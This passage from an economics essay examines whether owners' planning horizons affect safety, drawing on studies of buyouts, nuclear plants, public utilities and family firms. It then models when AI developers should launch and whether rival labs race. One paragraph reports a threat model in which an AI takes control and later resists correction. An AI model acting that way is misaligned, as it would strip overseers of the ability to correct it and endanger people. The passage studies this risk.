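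A former executive at the buyout firm Welsh, Carson, Anderson and Stowe told the researchers that plans sometimes assumed lower earnings for the first two years to pay for growth in years four and five. "You don't have that luxury in a public environment," the executive said. A buyout may therefore lengthen a listed company's planning horizon, since five years is a long time for a manager who worries about the next quarter, though a short one for a family that owns a company.

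Some of the data support this. Injuries fell more at companies that had shown possible signs of short-termism before the buyout, such as accounts that made earnings look better, coverage by many analysts, and shareholders who traded often. At companies that were already private, buyouts brought no clear change in injuries. Cohn and colleagues are cautious about both results, because the companies with these signs differed from other listed companies in many ways and the sample of private companies was small.

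The previous owner's horizon is unlikely to be the whole explanation for why nursing homes did worse. It could explain the result if funds mostly bought homes from owners who had planned to stay, but ManorCare was a listed company before Carlyle bought it. Gupta and colleagues also found more deaths when they looked only at the five largest deals, all for chains with more than a hundred homes.

Injuries fell less after buyouts that used more borrowing, although Cohn and colleagues had debt figures for only some of the companies. Cohn and Wardlaw (2013) found in *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* that injury rates rise with a company's debt. Injuries also rose when a company unexpectedly ran short of cash and fell when it received a windfall, especially if it was deep in debt. This suggests that some companies skimp on safety because they lack the money, regardless of how far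 ahead they would like to plan.

### Nuclear plants under new owners

Nuclear accidents are closer than workplace injuries to the kind of disaster that worries critics of powerful technology. From the late 1990s, many American states stopped setting the price of electricity from power plants, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. The new owners had to sell their power in a competitive market, and some policymakers feared they would cut corners.

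Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with the half that regulated utilities kept. After the sales, the reactors with new owners had fewer emergency shutdowns, fires and serious enforcement actions by the safety regulator, and their workers received less radiation. Hausman also cites research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, who found that output at the same plants rose by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, confirmed the rise in output with more years of data.

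Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe reactor loses money because it has to shut down. A nuclear plant costs a lot to build but little to run, so in a competitive market it earns a large profit for every hour it runs. Suppose a reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day and earns $20 per megawatt-hour above its running costs. A one-day shutdown would cost the owner $480,000, and a two-month shutdown about $29 million, not counting repairs.

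A regulated utility loses less when a reactor stands idle, because its customers may bear much of the cost. Regulators typically let it charge customers enough to cover its costs and earn a return on the money it has prudently invested. Benson (2019) points out in *Unbundling the Atom* that profit under such a system does not depend on how efficiently the company runs its plants.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. They found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*, but a result that depends on two years is weak evidence that safety improved. It is somewhat better evidence against the large decline in safety that the policymakers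 had feared, although serious events at reactors are so rare that the estimates are imprecise.

The new owners differed from the utilities mainly in how they earned their money. Many could expect to run a reactor for decades, unlike a buyout fund, which invests for the short term. The study is therefore better evidence about profit than about planning horizons.

The planning horizon matters more when a plant is about to close. Hausman warns that an owner with no future profits to protect may skip repairs. Suppose a reactor makes $150 million a year, and a serious incident would close it for good. With twenty years left to run, the lost profits would have a present value of about $1.6 billion at a discount rate of 7%. With one year left, they would be worth only $140 million. With twenty years left but a discount rate of 15%, they would be worth about $940 million. In this example, an approaching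 closing date weakens the incentive to prevent accidents much more than impatience does.

Hausman also thinks the result depends on a strict regulator. An owner fears a shutdown because officials can order one, and if they became more lenient, a plant could keep earning money in a dangerous condition. Limited liability also means that the owner would never pay the full cost of a meltdown. Lost output gives the owner a reason to prevent faults that stop a reactor for weeks, but much less reason to spend money on something that would only help in a catastrophe.

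### Governments as owners

If permanence makes owners more careful, governments should be among the most careful, because they rarely sell their water systems or go out of business. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) tested this using American environmental law, which applies to both public and private facilities. They examined about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and nearly 4,300 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

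Government-owned power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to violate clean air rules and 20% more likely to commit high-priority violations, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). Only about 5% of facilities had a high-priority violation in a given year, so the 20% difference is roughly one percentage point. Compared with private water utilities, public ones committed 14% more health violations, such as supplying water with too much of a contaminant. They were also 29% more likely to commit monitoring violations, such as failing to test the water on time.

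Konisky and Teodoro trace this to the cost of complying with regulations for a public agency. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to customers. A public one often has to persuade elected officials to raise water rates or taxes, and voters may object. These officials could shorten the utility's planning horizon, because they face an election long before new pipes wear out.

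Public agencies also face weaker penalties for breaking the rules. When regulators fine a city's water utility, they take money from the people they are supposed to protect, and they can hardly shut down a water utility or the US Navy. Public power plants and hospitals that broke clean air rules were 20% less likely than private ones to be fined. Agencies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam, then obtained an exemption through legislation.

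The main doubt is whether public and private facilities are comparable. Public hospitals may treat poorer patients, and a city may end up running a water system that no company wants. Konisky and Teodoro adjusted for local poverty and unemployment, the size of the facility and its past violations, but they did not follow facilities that changed owners. Health violations can also result from a polluted river rather than poor management. Monitoring violations are better evidence about management, since any utility can test its water on time, and the gap was wider for those violations.

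Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded in an earlier study that ownership made little difference to water utilities. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the study did find several differences that broadly agree with their own results. If regulators are also slower to record violations by other public bodies, the true gap is larger than the recorded one.

The study shows that permanent ownership does less to make owners follow the rules than having to pay for violations. Konisky does not think the answer is simply to privatize, because that can reduce accountability and lead companies to overspend on infrastructure.

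### Families, foundations and employees

*Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures* (Berrone, Cruz and colleagues, 2010) compared the pollution records of family-controlled and other listed companies, using a sample of 194 American firms that had to report their emissions between 1998 and 2002. The family-controlled firms had better records, especially near their own plants.

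A family that expects its grandchildren to run the company may well think further ahead than a professional manager. But patience alone would not explain why the difference was greatest locally, since a far-sighted owner would worry about any pollution that could lead to a lawsuit, wherever it occurred. Luis Gomez-Mejia, one of the researchers, emphasizes that people hold the family personally responsible when "the face of the firm is the face of the family," as Ruvinsky's *Unsoiled Reputations* quotes the argument. Gomez-Mejia thinks other companies could get the same benefit by making sure people know who made each decision.

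Families that behave well where outsiders can see them may take less care elsewhere. *Are family firms really more socially responsible* (Cruz, Larraza‐Kintana and colleagues, 2014) argues that family firms treat people outside the company better than other firms do, but treat people inside it, such as employees, worse. It is therefore risky to assume that a family firm that keeps its river clean also runs a safe factory. Comparisons between family firms and others also cannot rule out that families tend to keep companies in towns or industries where pollution is easier to control.

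Foundations control some large companies, including the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. A foundation has no heirs who might want to sell and no voters who object to higher prices, so it may be able to plan further ahead than a family or a government. The evidence on those other owners still gives reason to ask whether a foundation's board members would lose their positions or be blamed after an accident. If not, they might behave more like the owner of a public water utility than like a family whose company carries its name.

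Employees are another kind of owner that tends to stay. Some American companies hold shares for their workers in an employee stock ownership plan, which usually pays out when a worker leaves or retires. Rutgers (2024) links these plans to fewer workplace injuries, a difference about as large as the effect of having a union. Companies that were already safer may be more likely to adopt such a plan. If the plans do help, longer horizons are only one possible reason. These owners are also the people who would get hurt, so in Roe's terms, part of the harm to others has become harm to the owner.

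### What the safer owners had in common

The studies measure different things, and their percentages are not comparable in size. The direction of each result is still informative.

| Owner, compared with | Outcome | Difference | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyout funds, other for-profit nursing homes (Gupta and colleagues) | Deaths within 90 days | 11% higher | A simpler method gives 2% |
| Private equity firms, similar hospitals (Kannan and colleagues) | Harm that patients suffer in the hospital | 25% higher | Only 51 acquired hospitals |
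| Buyout funds, similar workplaces (Cohn and colleagues) | Injuries per worker | 11–15% lower | Funds may pick companies that are ready to improve |
| Independent power companies, regulated utilities (Hausman) | Reactor shutdowns, fires and enforcement | Lower | Lei and Tsai found a much weaker effect on shutdowns |
| Governments, private plants and hospitals (Konisky and Teodoro) | High-priority clean air violations | 20% higher | Facilities did not change owners |
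| Governments, private water utilities (Konisky and Teodoro) | Health violations | 14% higher | Water sources and customers may differ |
| Families, other listed companies (Berrone and colleagues) | Pollution | Lower | Families may own different kinds of companies |

Safety records are mixed among both owners who plan to sell and owners who plan to stay. No one could have predicted any of these records from the owner's planning horizon alone.

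The amount an accident costs the owner is a better guide to safety than how long the owner plans to stay. A reactor that shuts down stops earning money, and an injured worker brings lost time, higher insurance premiums and perhaps a fine. But a nursing home that gives poor care still receives the same daily payment from the government and may fill the bed again. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, quality fell mainly at homes with an above-average share of revenue from Medicare. Public water utilities face smaller penalties than private ones. These cases fit the theory of externalities better than the theory of short horizons.

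Visibility also helps explain the results, though less clearly. Cohn and colleagues cite research showing that restaurants' health ratings improved after buyouts, and a diner who dislikes a rating can eat elsewhere that evening. Family firms were cleanest where their neighbors could see them. But nursing homes also have public ratings, and hospitals record their infections, so information is not enough if the people who receive it cannot act on it. An elderly patient leaving a hospital may have only a day or two to choose a nursing home, and may take whichever is nearby.

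The evidence on debt is unusual because it comes from comparing buyouts with one another, so all the owners planned to sell. Nursing homes with more debt got worse, and workplaces with more debt improved less. Funds probably borrow more for some kinds of company than for others, so these comparisons don't prove that debt caused the results. They do suggest that limiting borrowing could protect patients and workers without changing how long investors stay.

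The effect of stricter regulation is harder to judge because none of these studies compared strict regulators with lenient ones. Hausman's account of the reactors depends on officials being willing to close an unsafe plant, and Konisky and Teodoro show that officials were more reluctant to punish public owners. Both are consistent with the idea that owners take care when someone can penalize them promptly.

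Researchers could isolate the effect of the exit date by comparing companies that the same fund bought early and late in its ten-year life. A late purchase leaves less time before the fund must return its investors' money, while the managers' share of the profit stays the same. If the companies bought late were less safe, even at similar levels of debt, the exit date would be the most likely cause.

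### Accidents too rare to leave a record

Most of these studies count events that happen fairly often. A company with 1,000 workers and the injury rate that Cohn and colleagues found before buyouts would record about 67 injuries a year, enough for a buyer to notice whether safety was improving. Major disasters are too rare to judge this way. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophic explosion, and neglect doubles it to 1 in 500. Over five years, a careful owner has a 99.5% chance of no explosion and a careless one has a 99% chance, so the two plants would almost certainly have the same record when sold.

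A permanent owner would have nearly the same difficulty. Over fifty years, the careful plant has about a 95% chance of avoiding an explosion and the neglected one about 90%. An owner could neglect a plant for that long and conclude from experience that the savings were safe.

In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people. Investigators found that managers under pressure to save money had cut a replacement pressure valve from draft budgets in each of the two previous years, and that the old valve's failure contributed to the accident. BP was a listed company with no set date for selling the refinery. The postponed replacement would not have appeared in BP's injury log before the explosion, so a prospective buyer would have needed engineers to inspect the refinery and ask what managers had cut from the budget.

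## When to release: impatience and the choice between launching now and waiting

A developer with a high discount rate has reason to launch sooner and accept more danger, because waiting for more safety work postpones income. But impatience can be a reason to launch later for people whose main gain from a technology would be a longer life.

### A model of the launch date

Suppose a launch today would have a chance p0 of causing a catastrophe, and safety work lowers that risk at a steady rate k. After T years of waiting, the risk is:

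p(T) = p0 × e^(−kT)

A successful launch earns the developer v a year from then on. While it waits, it earns b a year from products it already sells. A catastrophe ends both incomes. If the developer discounts at a rate r, a launch in year T is worth:

(b/r) × (1 − e^(−rT)) + e^(−rT) × (1 − p(T)) × v/r

The first part is the income from waiting, and the second is the expected income from launching.

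To find the best date, compare what a little more waiting gains with what it costs. Safety work removes risk at a rate of kp a year, and each percentage point removed saves a hundredth of v/r, the value of a successful launch. Meanwhile the developer gives up an expected income of (1 − p)v and keeps b. It should launch when the gain has fallen to the level of the cost. Dividing both by v gives:

kp/r = 1 − p − b/v

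Suppose a start-up has nothing else to sell, so b is zero. The risk today is 50%, and k is 0.5, so the risk falls by about 39% a year.

| Discount rate | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4 years | 9% |
| 15.7% (the average hurdle rate that Gormsen and Huber found) | 1.5 years | 24% |
| 30% | 0.6 years | 37.5% |
| 50% or more | None | 50% |

The start-up that discounts at 30% accepts about four times as much risk as the one that discounts at 5%. Both know they would lose everything in a catastrophe, so limited liability and harm to outsiders do not explain the difference. Some venture capital funds use rates above 50%, at which the start-up would not wait at all.

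A company with other income can wait longer. If its existing products earned half as much as the new product would, it would wait 4.8 years at a discount rate of 5% and 2 years at 30%.

A fund that plans to sell its stake in year two may do better to launch the product before the sale, unless buyers can see that waiting has made it safer.

### Counting the harm to other people

These start-ups ignore everyone else's losses. Let V be the value of a successful launch to the developer, and D the harm that a catastrophe would do to other people. With no other income, a developer that had to count both would launch when the risk reached:

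p = r/(r + k) × V/(V + D)

Suppose D is 100 times V, as when a $10 billion project could cause $1 trillion of harm. The developer that discounts at 5% would then wait 12.6 years, until the risk was below 0.1%. The one that discounts at 30% would wait 9.8 years and launch at a risk of about 0.4%.

In this example, an impatient developer that counted the harm to others would wait almost three times as long as a patient one that ignored it. Patience matters, but much less than whether the developer counts that harm. The long waits depend on safety work succeeding at the same rate for a decade. The example also leaves out rivals. In the race that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models, a catastrophe that would hurt every developer equally has no effect on when they launch.

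### How quickly safety improves

The best wait also depends on k, and is longest when safety work reduces the risk at a moderate rate. At a discount rate of 5% and an initial risk of 50%, the wait peaks at about 4.6 years, when the risk falls by roughly 15% a year. If the risk falls by only 5% a year, the reduction is too small to justify waiting, and the start-up launches at once. If it falls by 86% a year, the start-up waits only a year and a half.

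Nobody has measured k for AI. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can promise without knowing k. In the paper's worked example, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually every mental task, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. These numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

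Gan considers a plan in which a lab first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original path of development. Computing power quadruples each year in this scenario, so a lab that starts a year late can keep up the original pace with an eighth of its computers, instead of the half it would have needed a year earlier, and use the rest for more safety research. The plan has to keep the monthly risk near 1% and delay no stage of development by more than a year. If safety research is just productive enough to make that possible, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%.

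The lab's customers lose 13% of the value of its services over five years, but all of it over the first two. A lab that planned only two years ahead would see a plan with no income, while one that planned five years ahead would see a way to avoid most of the danger at a fairly small loss. If safety research turned out to be much less productive, though, no plan could keep both promises.

### When impatience delays a launch

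Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the choice from the position of people alive today, who might gain much more than money from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because everyone alive will otherwise die, usually within a few decades.

His first calculation treats the choice as now or never. People today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would defeat disease and aging, so that everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If a launch has a chance x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when:

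(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%

The answer depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The answer depends just as heavily on the assumption that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as a year now. With a discount rate of 3%, Bostrom's formulas value the long life at about 33 years today and the ordinary one at about 18, and the highest acceptable risk drops from 97% to 44%.

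Bostrom then lets people wait while safety improves. Let m0 be the yearly chance of death before superintelligence and m1 the chance afterward. Let Q be how many times better a year of life becomes. In the symbols of the launch-date model, people should launch once the risk has fallen to:

p = (m0 + r − (m1 + r)/Q) / (m0 + r + k)

If the death rate never changes, this reduces to the launch-date model, with the death rate added to the discount rate and 1/Q in place of b/v. If the death rate falls, discounting can lengthen or shorten the best wait. The table shows the best wait when the initial risk is 50% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year.

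| Life after a successful launch | No discounting | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much longer, but no better from year to year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Much longer and twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |

If launching a technology would make lives longer but no better, all the benefit would come in years that people would otherwise not have lived to see. An impatient person gives those years little weight but highly values the next few decades, which a catastrophe would take away, and so prefers to wait for more safety.

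When life also becomes better, waiting postpones a benefit that people could enjoy immediately. Impatience becomes a reason to hurry once Q is greater than 1 + (m0 − m1)/k, which in this example means life only has to become about 23% better.

This offers little reassurance about impatient companies. A company usually starts earning income soon after it launches, so it resembles the person who expects a better life right away. Discounting would make a company wait longer only if most of its reward for launching came from existing much longer.

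Bostrom mentions another way impatience could cause delay. People who fear an immediate danger far more than a slightly later one might set a launch date and then postpone it every time it arrived. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single company or international body controlled the decision.

He also doubts that safety improves at a steady rate. Researchers could learn much more once they had the finished system to study, so he expects rapid progress for a few weeks or months, somewhat slower progress for about a year, and then diminishing returns. If so, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely. Tests during the pause would help developers decide how long to wait. They could launch early if the system kept passing and wait longer if it kept failing.

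### People with less time left

The best date also differs from person to person. In the first row of the table with a 3% discount rate, someone with 10 years left to live would want to wait only 1.6 years, while someone with 60 years left would want to wait almost 15. The older person has less to lose in a catastrophe and may not survive a long delay. People who are ill are in the same position, and Bostrom argues that people who are poor or miserable also have more to gain from an early launch. He concludes that if society gives extra weight to the worst off, it should generally launch earlier.

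A short life expectancy and a high discount rate both make a person care less about distant years, but they have opposite effects on when that person would want to launch. An older person has a reason to launch sooner, because a successful launch would give them many more years to live. An impatient person would still care little about those extra years, so they have more reason to wait.

People also care about their families. A grandmother might accept a later release date for her grandchildren's sake, while they might prefer an earlier one for her sake. Bostrom thinks such concerns may roughly cancel out.

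### Bostrom's limits and his critics

Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Nobody can simply choose the launch date, and an attempt to delay it could backfire. Development could move to less careful countries or into secret military programs. Computer hardware could keep improving during a pause, making AI advance dangerously fast when the pause ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent, or governments could build an oppressive system to enforce it. Bostrom is more favorable to a leading developer using up its head start on a pause, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

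Despite these warnings, the Swedish mathematician Häggström calls Bostrom's recommendations reckless in *Full speed ahead!*. He objects that the calculations count only people alive today, and mostly their well-being rather than what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for a thousand-year life, though he cites no survey. He also points out that Bostrom never discusses consent. He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk.

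Häggström also accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey", a tactic in which someone promotes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one that it should hurry if only existing people matter. The accusation is partly unfair, since Bostrom states this condition in his subtitle and again before his first model. But his conclusion compares superintelligence to surgery without repeating the condition each time, and a policymaker could easily miss it.

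Readers made similar objections when Bostrom posted the paper online. Several said that existing people care about humanity's future, so a calculation that leaves out this concern does not describe their interests. Bostrom replied that he was not endorsing the view as a whole. He considers it one part of a reasonable moral outlook and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. He added that his earlier papers had done the same for the view that counts all future people, which is even further from how governments make decisions.

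To test how much the restriction matters, one reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the example with a 50% initial risk, 10% yearly safety progress and no discounting, this moves the launch from 9.4 years away to about 19.6 and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. A fairly small concern for the future therefore changes the launch date a great deal, which supports the critics.

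Other readers complained that Bostrom gave too little attention to ways of living longer that do not depend on superintelligence. His paper does include a case in which medicine sharply cuts the death rate before superintelligence arrives, which makes the best pause longer, but it does not estimate how likely that case is. In the discussion, Bostrom agreed that progress in anti-aging medicine, or in preserving people's bodies for later revival, would be a good reason to wait longer.

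Some also feared outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI. Bostrom's formulas treat a catastrophe as the loss of all future life, so including worse outcomes would lower the acceptable risk.

### Counting future generations

Someone who counts every future generation equally has much less reason to hurry. If humanity could last for millions of years, a delay of a few decades takes up very little of that time. The main danger of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first.

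In the launch-date model, the yearly chance of extinction from other causes then replaces the discount rate. Suppose that chance is 0.1%, the risk from launching AI today is 50%, and safety work again cuts the AI risk by 10% a year. The best wait is about 38 years, and the risk at launch is 0.9%. If the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 1%, the best wait falls to about 17 years and the risk at launch rises to 9%.

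Safety work may not continue to succeed at that rate for 38 years, so the exact dates mean little. The comparison with Bostrom's result of 9.4 years is more useful. Both calculations start with the same danger and neither discounts for impatience, so the difference comes from whose future each one counts. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, for someone who counts future people, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely.

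### Growth against survival

In some models, patience makes no difference. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by about 10% but adds a 1% chance of human extinction. Society chooses how many years to use it. To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that survivors keep their new standard of living forever.

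A higher discount rate shrinks the value of that future standard of living and the loss from extinction by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the decision. Society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly extinction risk. With these numbers, g/δ is 10. A year of life for the average American is now worth roughly $250,000, or about six times a year's consumption. Because six is less than 10, some use of AI is worthwhile.

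The stopping point depends on how quickly the benefits of extra wealth fade. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society should use the AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold at a one-in-three risk of extinction. Economists often assume that the benefits fade faster. On one standard assumption, society should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk. If the extinction risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, society should never start using the AI.

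The prospect of longer life again changes how much risk is acceptable. In later slides, Jones (2025) puts the highest acceptable risk at 2% or less if extra wealth quickly loses its value to people, but at about 25% if AI would also halve death rates. A fourth television is worth little to most people, but extra years of life keep their value. Someone who would otherwise die of cancer may also see little difference between that and dying because of AI.

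Patience matters again once society can pause to make AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to include a six-month pause that lowers the later yearly risk by 5% or 10%. The pause helps only if extra wealth loses its value slowly as people get richer, and either people have a low discount rate or the pause achieves the 10% reduction. As in the launch-date model, the income from AI starts soon after its release, so impatience is a reason to release it sooner.

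### Whether the danger itself makes people impatient

So far, we have assumed that the discount rate does not depend on the danger. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that recognizing a risk of extinction makes people more impatient, which weakens their incentive to prevent it.

Their reasoning starts from the chance that anyone will be there to enjoy a future benefit. Let m be a person's yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes, x the yearly chance of human extinction, and f the birth rate. A benefit t years away then gets a weight of:

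- for one selfish person, (1 − m)^t × (1 − x)^t, which is a discount rate of about m + x;
- for a family whose births replace its deaths, (1 + f)^t × (1 − m)^t × (1 − x)^t = (1 − x)^t, which is a discount rate of about x.

A family planning for the future can largely ignore individual deaths, because children can enjoy what their parents do not live to see. In an extinction, the children die too, and having more of them offers no protection. If people come to believe that the annual risk of extinction is 5% instead of 1%, the value they place on a benefit thirty years away falls from 74% of its full value to 21%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that this makes investments in the future less attractive, including those that would help prevent extinction.

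The conclusion is right for an investment that leaves x unchanged, such as a pension. A measure that reduces x also lowers the discount rate, which makes the whole future more valuable. Suppose people discount at 2% for other reasons, so the future is worth 1/(0.02 + x) years of life today. The table shows what they gain by halving the extinction risk.

| Yearly extinction risk | Value of the future | Gain from halving the risk | Gain as a share of that value |
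|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 47.6 years | 1.2 years | 2% |
| 1% | 33.3 years | 6.7 years | 20% |
| 10% | 8.3 years | 6.0 years | 71% |

Halving a 10% risk adds slightly fewer years than halving a 1% risk, because much of the danger remains. But those years are a far larger share of the time people have left, so people should be willing to give up more of their other plans to get them. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge an exception when people believe a measure will reduce the risk. That exception covers most of the decisions that matter here, including a developer's choice to delay its own launch.

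Their argument applies better to someone who cannot reduce the danger. If the start-up that discounts at 5% believes there is a 10% chance each year of a catastrophe it can do nothing about, perhaps because of a rival, its effective discount rate rises to 15%. It then waits 1.5 years instead of 3.4 and accepts a 23% risk from its own launch instead of 9%.

Spending on prevention is justified for society as a whole even without counting future generations. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that the value usually placed on a life in the United States implies paying $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's economic output per person. In most of the cases he considers, it is worth spending at least 1% of national income each year to reduce the risk from AI, though the amount depends on how effective the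 spending is.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) similarly find that even a low chance of extinction justifies large investments in AI safety. If the risk cannot be brought to zero, a government acting in everyone's interest might refuse to develop the most powerful AI at all. The main exception, which Jones also found, is when people never tire of getting richer.

Growiec and Prettner also consider dangers that appear long after a launch. An AI that took control could cause extinction because its goals were wrong from the start, or because they later proved harmful and it resisted correction. To illustrate this, they assign a 50% chance to each of four steps: someone develops such an AI, it takes control, its goals are wrong from the start, and, if they are not, it later resists correction. The overall chance of disaster is then about 19%, a third of which comes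 from the later failure.

In the launch-date model, a successful launch ends the danger. If a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe remained afterward, success would be worth 17% less to a developer that discounts at 5%, but only 3% less to one that discounts at 30%. The impatient developer would therefore have much less reason to delay the launch to fix a fault that might take decades to cause harm.

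## Rivals: whether patient developers find it easier to hold back together

A developer that waits for more safety work may lose the market to a rival that does not. If both kept a promise to wait, neither would fall behind, but each could gain in the short run by breaking it while the other waited.

Suppose two AI companies each earn $10 billion a year if both develop slowly and $8 billion a year if both race, because racing causes costly accidents. A company that races while its rival holds back earns $20 billion that year. From then on the rival races too. Breaking the promise therefore gains $10 billion now and loses $2 billion in every later year, a loss with a present value of $2 billion / r. A company keeps its promise if:

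2/r ≥ 10, so r ≤ 20%

The company holds back at a discount rate of 5%, where the lost income is worth $40 billion, but races at 30%, where it is worth less than $7 billion.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If the rival needs two years to notice, the cheater collects the extra $10 billion twice, and only companies that discount at less than about 9.5% keep the promise. A known end date can destroy restraint altogether. If the contest will certainly stop after year five, nothing deters either company from racing that year, so both will do so whatever happens. A company that cheats in year four therefore loses nothing by it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. A 10% chance each year that the contest ends does much less damage, about the same as adding 11 or 12 percentage points to the discount rate.

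The "shadow of the future" is political scientists' term for the weight that rivals give to their later dealings. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives the example of two states that leave each other's spy satellites alone because each knows the other would retaliate.

### A disaster that ruins both firms

The companies in this example fear only each other's retaliation. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, add a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever, whichever firm caused it. Their model works as follows:

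- Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. Its capability is all the progress it has made so far.
- A safety threshold marks how much capability safety research can handle. It advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.
- While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can happen. The hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, never falls as that firm gets further ahead of safety, and it usually rises.
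- A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns a profit of e^(αA − βB). Its own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance.

Pacing here means advancing at speed g, which keeps a developer level with the threshold and carries no risk. Because the hazard rate can change during a race, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the actual rate.

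Profits grow at α − β if both firms race and at g(α − β) if both pace, so pacing lowers each firm's growth rate by (1 − g)(α − β). When the effective hazard is below that amount, a firm loses more from slower growth than from the danger, and pacing cannot last.

A firm that slows down alone gives up more than one whose rival slows down too. It loses (1 − g)α of growth from its own capability, while its rival's progress keeps reducing its profit. Against a rival that always races, a leader will slow down only if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α.

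With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are:

(1 − 0.5) × (2 − 1) = 0.5

(1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1

| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Only pacing |

The unit of time is arbitrary. If one unit is ten years, profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race, and the cutoffs are hazard rates of 5% and 10% a year.

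Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Suppose the effective hazard is 9% a year and both firms discount at 30%. If the firms start level, at the threshold, each is worth 4 times its current yearly profit if both pace and 3.45 times if both race. But if one firm is slightly ahead and its rival will race whatever happens, the leader gets 3.45 times its yearly profit by racing at once and 3.40 times by slowing until the rival catches up. The leader therefore races, although both firms would prefer that neither did.

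Below the lower cutoff, neither firm wants to pace. An effective hazard of 4% a year would not slow either of them, though everyone else might find that risk unacceptable. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also counted some of the harm to others.

Pacing also depends on where the firms start. If safety is only a little behind capabilities, the leader pauses until it catches up. If safety is far behind, a pause would sacrifice too much growth, and existing capabilities would still create danger during it. The leader then races forever, even where pacing could have lasted if safety had started less far behind.

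### How the discount rate changes the outcome

Patience favors pacing in this model because most of the danger comes late in a race. In the 9% example, each year of racing adds about 3.2 percentage points to the yearly hazard rate, so the rate is about 3% after one year and 32% after ten. A patient firm gives those later years more weight. Reworking the example with other discount rates gives:

| Discount rate | Effective hazard | What can last |
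|---|---|---|
| 15% | 12.6% a year | Only pacing |
| 30% | 9.0% a year | Either racing or pacing |
| 70% | 4.7% a year | Only racing |

In this example, two firms that discounted at 70%, like the most impatient venture capital funds, would always race. Fudenberg and Koh also show that when the hazard is low and firms discount heavily enough, no threat or promise, however elaborate, can stop them from racing. The 70% row meets both conditions.

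The discount rate makes no difference to the cutoffs, however, if the hazard rate jumps to a fixed level as soon as a firm passes the threshold and stays there. In that case the firm faces the same trade-off between growth and danger every year, so it does not matter which years it cares about most. Whether patience helps therefore depends on whether danger keeps rising as capability gets further ahead of safety, which nobody has measured for AI.

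Faster safety research also favors pacing, because a firm that stays level with the threshold then gives up less growth. But if the hazard rises steadily as firms move further past the threshold, racing can persist even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

### Models that rivals cannot see

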